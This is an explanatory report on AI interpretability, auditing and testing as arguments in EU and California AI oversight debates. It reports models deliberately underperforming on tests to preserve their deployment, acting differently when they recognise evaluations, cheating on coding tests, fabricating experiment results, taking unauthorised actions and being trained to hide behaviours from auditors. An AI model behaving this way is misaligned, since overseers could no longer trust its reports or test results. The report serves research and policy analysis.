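# Claims that AI models are or are not understood, as arguments for and against AI oversight laws

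## What does it mean to say that an AI model is or is not understood?

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in the European Union, California and the US Congress argued over laws for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Part of the argument was about how well anyone understands these models. Some people told legislators that the models are "black boxes" whose makers cannot explain them, and that the law should therefore require companies to test them. Others said researchers had already solved the black-box problem. A third group thought researchers knew too little for anyone to write workable rules.

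These claims are hard to compare because "nobody understands this model" can mean several things. It can mean that nobody can explain in detail how the model's internal computations produce its outputs, or that nobody can reliably predict, before testing, what a new model will be able to do. It can also be a complaint that the developer knows something about the model, its data or its tests and does not disclose it. A law that deals with one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

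### How developers train a model

The models in dispute are neural networks, which are very long calculations arranged in layers of small units. These units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum to the next layer. Text enters the network as numbers, and the last layer produces a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect, but not the weights, which start out random.

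Training sets the network's weights. Developers run a passage of text through the network and compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, so it is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. The developers then use calculus to find, for all the weights at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, and an algorithm moves each weight slightly in that direction. They repeat this with the next batch of text.

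DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), shows the scale of training. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so the cycle of guess, penalty and adjustment ran at least about 350,000 times. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), of which about 49 billion are used for any one token. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, partly by rewarding good answers, and trained a single model to imitate them.

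Developers design "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge", according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Nobody writes down how the model should answer a question about tax law, for example. Developers can therefore know the whole architecture, read every weight and repeat any calculation without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. The arithmetic is in a sense an explanation, but it runs to billions of multiplications per token, with nothing to show what each one contributes. Models also spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

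People want an explanation that is much shorter than a full record of a model's computations but still true. OpenAI's researchers could give one for a small, specially built model that closes quotations in computer code. The model stores the type of the opening quotation mark and copies that type at the end. Interpretability is the search for such explanations in a model's internal numbers and computations. Legislators often call it explainability, though that word properly means something looser, the ability to give a person an understandable reason for a particular output.

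Developers can also use training methods without fully understanding why they work. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers ran into sudden jumps in the loss. They let the part of the network that routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks use slightly out-of-date weights, and they capped certain internal values at 10. Both changes worked, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes a full theoretical understanding of why as an open question.

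### What "black box" runs together

*Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) uses "black box" for a system whose inputs and outputs may be known but whose path from one to the other is hard to determine. This definition concerns only the opacity of the mechanism. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) attributes the opacity of black-box systems both to the technical complexity of the algorithms and to many of them being proprietary.

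Their main example shows why it matters which one is meant. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs. No progress in interpretability would give an official that access. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) draws a related distinction between "shallow" opacity, where a system is opaque to users and the people affected, and "standard" opacity, where it is opaque to experts too.

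The complaint that a company keeps its model secret is different from the complaint that nobody understands how the model works, and it is mainly the second that applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek has published the weights, along with the number of layers (61) and most other details of the architecture, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and inspect any number inside it. But how those numbers produce the model's outputs is still as opaque to DeepSeek as to everyone else.

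The training data are the reverse case. *DeepSeek-V4* describes them as mathematical content, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", without specifying which web pages or whose documents. DeepSeek collected the files and could publish a list, but outsiders cannot recover that list from the weights.

Knowing what a model can do is also separate from knowing how it works. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro, before its final rounds of training, against V3.2, an older model less than half its size. V4-Pro scored nearly twice as high on a test of factual recall (55.2 against 28.3) but lower on a programming test (59.2 against 63.9). Anyone can now look up how it did on those two tests, but its internal mechanism is no better understood than before. Conversely, even if researchers traced every computation in V4-Pro, they would probably still have to train its successor to find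 out what the successor could do.

A table of results can't show whether the engineers saw them coming. For that one has to look at attempts to forecast, and these have gone well for the average and badly for the particulars. As developers add parameters (p) and data (d), the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers usually write as

L(p, d) = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

where E is a floor that no amount of either gets below, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to smaller models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out the odd combination that results: a predictable loss, and specific capabilities that nobody can predict. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve with scale in a reliable way. Lourie's earlier study, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream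 Tasks* (2025), gives one reason. On some tasks the curve has a break in it, so that results from small models hold no information about what happens on the far side.

This unpredictability has limits. Some apparent jumps in capability shrink when researchers use a better measure of success. Lourie and colleagues also rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. If that holds, new capabilities will mostly surprise whoever first reaches a new level of loss. But rival companies don't share their training data, so one company's experience is an uncertain guide to what another's next model can do.

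Publishing a model's weights removes some secrecy but leaves a good deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that release weights, averaged 30, below the average of about 41 for all 13. (The scores predate V4.) IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, and a model trained on a test's questions will score too well on it.

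Some developers disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with the training data, the code and the intermediate versions, a practice that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls "fully open" as against "open-weight". Little about these models remains secret, and researchers can even trace a model's written reasoning back to the training data. But knowing where a phrase came from is not the same as knowing how the weights produced it. The models' abilities also remained hard to predict. The team wanted to base design decisions on small, cheap trial models, but found that such models can do no better than chance on certain tasks and had to devise substitute measures.

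### What "transparency" can mean

Politicians tend to respond to opacity by calling for transparency, a term that is also ambiguous. It can mean explaining a model's outputs, disclosing documents or opening the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has open weights, and its documentation covers the architecture in detail but has little detail on the data. The model can also write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. This looks like an explanation of the output and may be useful as one, but OpenAI warns that relying fully on such text is "a brittle strategy".

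Scholars disagree about whether the law should prioritize explainability or transparency. Pavlidis holds that explainability is much harder to achieve but more important, because without it the authorities cannot supervise anything. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft EU law, feared the effects of that ranking, because companies write the explanations themselves. If an explanation replaces disclosure, the company decides what outsiders see, nobody can check the explanation against the system itself, and the company keeps its secrets.

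The disagreement is partly about who the information is for. Someone whose benefits have stopped needs a reason in words, not a file of 1.6 trillion numbers. A regulator or a journalist may be better off with the raw documents. For the largest models, the worry about explanations currently seems stronger because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the techniques for producing them rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Open weights, unlike documents or explanations, let outsiders test the model without asking permission. But developers can't recall the weights after releasing them, even if someone later discovers that the model is dangerous.

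### The legal duties at stake

Most of the proposals apply only to frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, which statutes often define by the computing power used to train them. The EU has its own category of "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. The proposals differ in what they would require of developers.

A testing mandate is a legal duty to assess a model for specified dangers before or after its release. It addresses the unpredictability of a model's capabilities. The usual method is behavioural testing, or evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen tasks, so it neither requires nor produces knowledge of how the model works. It also reveals only what the tests cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage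 points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

The remedy for corporate secrecy is a disclosure mandate, which requires companies to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents. A mandate can reveal only what the company knows. A legislature could order DeepSeek to list its training data, but could not usefully order it to explain how its model works, because DeepSeek has no such explanation. Outside audits also address secrecy, specifically the suspicion that a company's disclosures are incomplete or untrue. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it reports, but can't interpret the model's weights any better than the people who built it.

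A duty to give affected people an explanation is the one that addresses a lack of understanding of how a model works. If experts understand the model and only the affected people don't, the deployer can comply by passing on what it knows. If experts don't understand it either, the deployer may have no accurate explanation to give, and lawmakers then have to choose between accepting a plausible explanation that may be wrong and forbidding the use.

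Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives companies a reason to find out what their models do, though it doesn't directly answer any of the three complaints. Opacity of mechanism and secrecy both make liability harder to establish, because a claimant has to trace the harm to something the developer did, and the developer shares responsibility with the firms that build on the model and the people who use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still unclear whether existing liability law can handle these difficulties.

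### Legislative terms and dates

This report uses several terms from legislative procedure. A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and give the reasons for it. Courts may use recitals to interpret the binding articles, but recitals don't create duties themselves. A committee analysis is a briefing that the staff of a California legislative committee write before a hearing, covering what a bill would do and who supports and opposes it. A veto is an executive's refusal to approve a bill that the legislature has passed. In California, it stops the bill unless two-thirds of each house vote to override it. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The moratorium proposed in 2025 was a form of preemption that would have stopped US states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

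According to Pavlidis's chronology, the EU started first, with a proposal in April 2021 and a final text in December 2023. The last months of the EU negotiations overlapped with the US Senate's first organised round of advice on AI, a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums.

| Arena | Measure | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021; Parliament's vote on its position, June 2023; agreed text, December 2023; entry into force, August 2024; first duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 |
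| California | SB 1047 | Introduction, February 2024; veto, September 2024 |
| California | SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025; governor's signature, September 2025; entry into force, January 2026 |
| US Congress | Senate AI Insight Forums | September to December 2023 |
| US Congress | Moratorium on state AI laws | House approval, May 2025; removal by the Senate, July 2025 |

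## How much of a model's inner workings can researchers explain?

In late 2023, researchers could explain a few behaviours of small models in detail, but almost nothing about models as large as the ones the proposed laws were meant to cover. Some people were nonetheless telling legislators that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. One of the fullest explanations covered a single grammatical habit of GPT-2 small, an already obsolete model that OpenAI had released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) showed how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

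The most promising recent advance came in October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic broke down the activity of the 512 neurons in a single-layer language model into more than 4,000 patterns. Many of these had a recognisable meaning, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Nobody knew then whether the method would work on a model the size of GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and has 96 layers. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that it did, and recalled that this had been a major worry.

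### Turning activations into labelled features

Researchers can learn little from a single neuron, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. To separate these things, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It works on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

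Templeton and colleagues ran a large amount of text through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, and recorded the activations at one point about halfway through its layers. This gave them a list of numbers, x, for each token. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of features, f_1, f_2 and so on, and then tries to rebuild x from the features alone:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

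x' = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ...

Here d_i is the pattern of activations that feature i stands for. Training adjusts w, b, c and d to make the following sum as small as possible:

|x − x'|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + ...)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder therefore describes each token with a small selection from its list. For Sonnet, this selection averaged fewer than 300 features out of millions.

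Researchers have to work out what a feature means by looking up the passages on which it is most active and describing what those passages have in common. One of Sonnet's features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it. To check whether the feature affected the model's output, the team forced its activity to ten times the normal maximum, and Sonnet started describing itself as the bridge. The team also found features for flattery, deception and security flaws in code.

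The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but only roughly 12 million of them were ever active. The reconstructions missed up to a third of the variation in the activations, and the work covered one point in the network. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. They thought finding all the features this way would take far more computing power than training Sonnet had. They also warned against reading too much into alarming features. Any model trained on novels and news would represent deception, so a feature for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone.

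### Tracing the route to one answer

Features show what a model represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic addressed this in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* described a method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first trained a stand-in for part of Haiku's computation, built from about 30 million sparse features spread over all its layers. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They dropped the weak contributions to get a diagram called an attribution graph, which they simplified by grouping related features by hand. Because the stand-in is only an approximation, they tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself and checking whether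 the output changed as predicted.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted another finding, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

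Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A company that passed on this account to comply with a law requiring explanations would be giving a false one, probably without knowing it.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen the prompts themselves, and even a good graph captured only part of what the model was doing. A person also needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The share is therefore probably lower for the long documents and multi-step tasks that people give to commercial models.

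### The negative results of 2025

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. Linear probes, which are among the simplest tools available, did better and needed little compute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, with the weights fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

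*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that autoencoders looked good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the improvement kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong method to compare autoencoders with.

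These results are less damaging than they sound, because a probe can only find what somebody has already labelled, whereas the main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might find something nobody was looking for. Anthropic kept using them, and in April 2026 it screened transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for unusually strong features linked to deception and similar concerns. But researchers needed a separate test of how well sparse autoencoders find the unexpected.

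### Finding faults that researchers planted

Researchers can run that test by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking someone who doesn't know what the fault is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or arguing against AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either documents describing it or sample conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

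The investigator was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text from a wide variety of openings written by a second AI model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator slightly worse on models with the more thorough training against confession. The hardest group combined that training with behaviours learned from sample conversations, and the average across all tools for that group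 was 22.2%.

Some tools worked better in particular cases than their averages suggest. In one version of the model that argues against AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With sparse autoencoders, which pointed to features concerning AI governance, the investigator found it in 8, but with each of two text-only tools the figure was 15. Another model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the known tests. In that case, the autoencoder produced features about programming problems, but the investigator failed to work out what they meant. A more capable investigator might do better, so the percentages aren't an upper limit on what the tools can achieve.

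Other methods have done better on fewer models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its technique, which retrains only some of a model's parameters, worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour clearly and often, which is reasonable for testing a method but leaves out the subtle cases. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three odd objectives in each of two models, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They traced each objective to internal features, and when they suppressed those features, the share of relevant answers showing the objective fell from 100% to zero. But they built their detector from answers that already showed the objective. The result is evidence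 that someone who has seen a fault can locate it inside the model, which is easier than discovering it.

All these figures may also overstate how well the tools work, because a fault planted by narrow training can leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted faults carries over to natural ones.

### Reading activations as text

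The best evidence on natural faults comes from a newer method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. The method trains two copies of the model under study together. One learns to turn an activation into a short description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the larger the reward. After training, 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations could be recovered from the descriptions.

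These descriptions helped Anthropic investigate a fault before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, based on trivial cues. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

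The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention things that aren't in the text, such as a particular king when the passage names only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for recurring themes and check important claims by other means. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt, because training rewards a description only for being useful to the copy that reads it, not for being true. In the paper's test, an autoencoder started out giving fairly plausible descriptions, but further training reduced its plausibility score from 21% to 7.6%. The paper says only that this would cast doubt on the method if it holds at larger scale. The result does suggest that the descriptions are readable in large part because of how researchers set up the two copies.

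By September 2026 the method was a regular part of Anthropic's checks. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report published with the model), an AI investigator used it on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In one, the model had rewritten part of a computer game and claimed that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no means of running anything. The readout at those words described a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The transcript alone showed that the claim was false, but the readout added some evidence that the model's internal state differed from the one behind an honest mistake.

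The card describes ten patterns of this kind but doesn't claim to show how often they occur. The investigator started from suspicious transcripts, and those can't be used to estimate how common the patterns are in ordinary use.

### When a model can recognise a test

Behavioural testing assumes that a model will act in use as it did in the test. If its outputs depend on whether a prompt looks like a test, a good result can mean either that the model is safe or that it behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test. More tests of the same kind can't separate these explanations. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up the signs of a test, which can affect what it does, "evaluation awareness". The term needn't imply consciousness.

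Some models' written reasoning mentions that they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when the testing organisation Apollo examined Meta's Muse Spark, the model's reasoning named Apollo and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". The model also deliberately underperformed on some tests to preserve its deployment. A tester who reads the reasoning can at least discount results like these.

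Often a model's text gives no sign that it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple readout of the activations could distinguish tests from other prompts in every model studied. Its best scores were above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they only partly matched what the models wrote. In versions of the Olmo models from different stages of training, the signal was present before developers trained the models as assistants, and later training on example answers strengthened it. So the signal can arise without developers doing anything unusual, and it may be hard to avoid in a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing.

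Internal evidence gives some idea of how often models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview privately registered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. For later models, the company counted only transcripts where readouts of the model's internal state linked the recognition of a test to a concrete choice. By this stricter measure, the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. These figures depend on AI judges interpreting fallible readouts. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readouts mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary traffic, and less often once they had made a test more realistic, as one would expect if the readouts were picking up something real.

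Researchers can also suppress the internal signal and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to comply with harmful instructions and misuse, so the ordinary tests may have made it look somewhat safer than it was. But Anthropic said that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the signal removed a safeguard that would also work in real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz thought this shouldn't be very hard to check.

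The published results for Mythos 5.2 are less informative on this point. A critic writing as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because the 43% could mean that the model behaved either better or worse than it would have in real use. The Mythos 5.1 card has examples of both, including cases where the readouts showed the model treating the environment as fake and taking an unauthorised action anyway.

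### What reaches a release decision

Anthropic uses evidence about a model's inner workings in its alignment assessment, a judgement of whether the model has harmful tendencies of its own. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives this assessment as one of four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. The others concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the way the company trained its current models. One limitation the company lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

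Interpretability is part of the decision to release a model, but it is hard to find a case where it settled that decision. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1 indicated a significant misalignment concern, and released the model. Behaviour was the decisive evidence in two other decisions. Anthropic had recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In the spring, it had also held Mythos Preview back from the public because of what the model could do in a cyberattack, according to *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on that model's card.

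The risk rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 while the measured share of test-aware transcripts rose. Keeping the rating may be right, since it also depends on many other things, but outsiders can't tell how high the share would have to rise to change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such marginal judgements "a function of vibes", though he thinks they mostly lead to good decisions and tentatively agrees with this one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions rather than independent judgement. The text-based readouts have the same problem, because they come from copies of the model.

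### What a developer could certify to a regulator

A developer can certify that it found a fault much more reliably than it can certify that no fault exists. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and an audit detects it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. An audit that finds nothing then lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 22% average detection rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 8%. Real audits also raise false alarms, and nobody knows their detection rate for faults that arose naturally.

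| Evidence | What a developer could certify | What it could not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | The model represents a certain concept, and changing the feature changes the output | The list of concepts is complete, or a concept is absent because no feature for it turned up |
| Circuit tracing | These were some of the main steps behind one answer, and interventions confirmed them | The model will reach other answers in the same way |
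| Linear probes | A monitor catches a named danger at a stated rate on stated examples | The monitor will catch dangers for which nobody has labelled examples |
| Audits of models with planted faults | The audit team finds known kinds of fault at a stated rate | The model on sale has no hidden fault |
| Activations translated into text | A readout led to a fault that other evidence confirmed | A single readout is true |
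| Tests repeated with test awareness suppressed | Behaviour changed by a stated amount when researchers weakened the signal | The model will behave in use as it did in either test |

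## Does a lack of understanding justify a legal duty to test?

Whether the law should require a developer to test a model depends on the harm the model could do, what tests can find and the drawbacks of delay, as well as on how well researchers understand the model. People arguing about AI laws often leave out premises about the first three. The table supplies them for four arguments that legislators heard.

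| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Test because models are opaque | Nobody can explain in detail how the models work. Some of them could do serious harm. Outsiders' tests would reveal some of the danger. | The law should require outside tests or audits. |
| Opacity is solved | Researchers can now explain how the models work. Opacity was the only reason for special rules. | Special rules are unnecessary. |
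| Too early to test | Nobody can explain in detail how the models work. The science of testing is too young for anyone to certify that a model is safe. A duty to test is worth having only if someone can certify safety. | A mandate is premature. |
| Research first | Understanding is improving. Rules written later will be better, and waiting for them costs little. | Legislators should fund research and wait. |

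People who want to require tests now and people who think it is too early agree that nobody can explain the models. They disagree about testing because they expect different things from a test. Tests meant to catch dangerous models are useful even if they work only some of the time, but tests meant to certify safety have to work nearly always.

### Testing without an explanation

Opacity can justify testing only when there is also evidence of possible harm. Few people would want the state to audit a network that sorts holiday photographs, even though it is opaque too. For frontier models, there is some evidence of possible harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests changed what the companies did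 even though the companies could not explain the models in detail.

Medicine has long relied on tests of treatments whose mechanisms are unknown. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of lithium, which doctors prescribe without understanding how it works. The paper accepts opaque AI in clinics on similar grounds, but only where a person stays involved in the decision. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the comparison with drugs misguided, because some medical tools demand more understanding than others. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to control the ways they can fail. This is a good reason to want explanations in addition to tests, rather than instead of them.

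Testing the finished model also provides information that documents about it can't. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the same training data or architecture can produce models that behave very differently. It concludes that an auditor needs at least to be able to choose inputs for the trained model and see its outputs. It compares this to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. The paper goes too far when it adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, since Meta's Muse Spark deliberately underperformed on some of its tests.

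Opacity makes tests less informative as well as more necessary, which is a harder problem for supporters of testing. An engineer who understands a wing knows which loads are dangerous, so a few well-chosen tests can replace many others. Nobody has a similar list of dangers for a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, which a tester could easily overlook. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a wing, though a test that finds a danger is still useful even if others were missed.

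### When testing is still a young science

People who call a mandate premature are largely right about certification. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, and computer scientists can't yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI. Even some supporters of strict regulation accept that it can't start at once. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regulation, under which a developer needs official permission to proceed, but says significant work has to come first.

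How much a lack of understanding matters depends on the kind of rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, assessing their risks both internally and independently, and reporting incidents.

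Nobody has a reliable pass mark for AI safety tests. A law that forbids release until a developer has shown that its model is safe needs one, but a legal duty to run tests and report the results does not.

The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because customers and courts may treat a good report as a certificate and a bad one as a fail. A statute that names particular tests could also keep companies using them long after better ones exist. On cost, Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures. Those commitments are reassuring about the three companies but are little evidence of what a smaller developer could afford.

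### From "complex and opaque" to auditing: California's AB 1405

Both of these arguments appear in the papers on AB 1405, a 2025 California bill to create a public register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, first describes the benefits of AI models and their risks, which include help with weapons and cyberattacks, discrimination, and evasion of human control. It then says that people have increasingly advocated independent auditing as a foundation for any comprehensive oversight of the models' development, given the lack of such oversight and "how complex and opaque these models can be".

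The staff don't explain why an auditor could overcome the opacity. An auditor can help if "opaque" means that companies withhold information, but has no special insight into computations that nobody can explain.

An earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), is clearer on this point. It calls most AI systems "black boxes" that are "concealed by company trade secrets". Its main historical example is a flight-booking system that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the system always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended the practice to Congress as the reason for building the system. The company understood how its algorithm worked, and the audit exposed what it had kept secret.

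The Senate staff's further reasons for auditing hardly depend on opacity either. The staff expect mandatory audits to stop companies from competing by skimping on safety, to leave a record that courts can use to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and to make up for the state's own lack of expertise. These reasons would apply equally to a product that everyone understood. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared AI audits to financial audits, which are required even though accounting is well understood.

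The bill would not have required any audits. The Senate staff noted that no state law yet required the kind of audit the bill covered, although pending bills would. The bill would have prepared for a mandate that might come later, a much smaller step than the opening argument could support.

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made the "too early" argument in a letter opposing the bill. It called AI auditing "immature" because the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. The alliance preferred impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves.

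This objection concerns the auditing profession and would stand even if researchers fully understood the models. It also partly supports the bill, which would have set some rules of professional conduct, including a ban on auditors taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The lack of standards was a bigger problem. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", but the Assembly staff admitted that no consensus framework existed.

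The Assembly staff replied that developers' tests of their own systems have no agreed standard either, so the objection applies equally to existing practice. They also said that many AI auditing firms already exist, largely because New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of hiring software. If the staff are right about the cause, a mandate can help create the profession needed to carry it out, though a growing number of auditors doesn't show that their audits are good.

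The Assembly passed AB 1405 by 62 votes to 4, and two Senate committees then approved it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Audits came up again in July 2026, when the Assembly committee considered a Senate bill for a state commission on AI standards and safety. The staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), opens with a quotation praising audits.

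### Why well-understood machines still undergo tests

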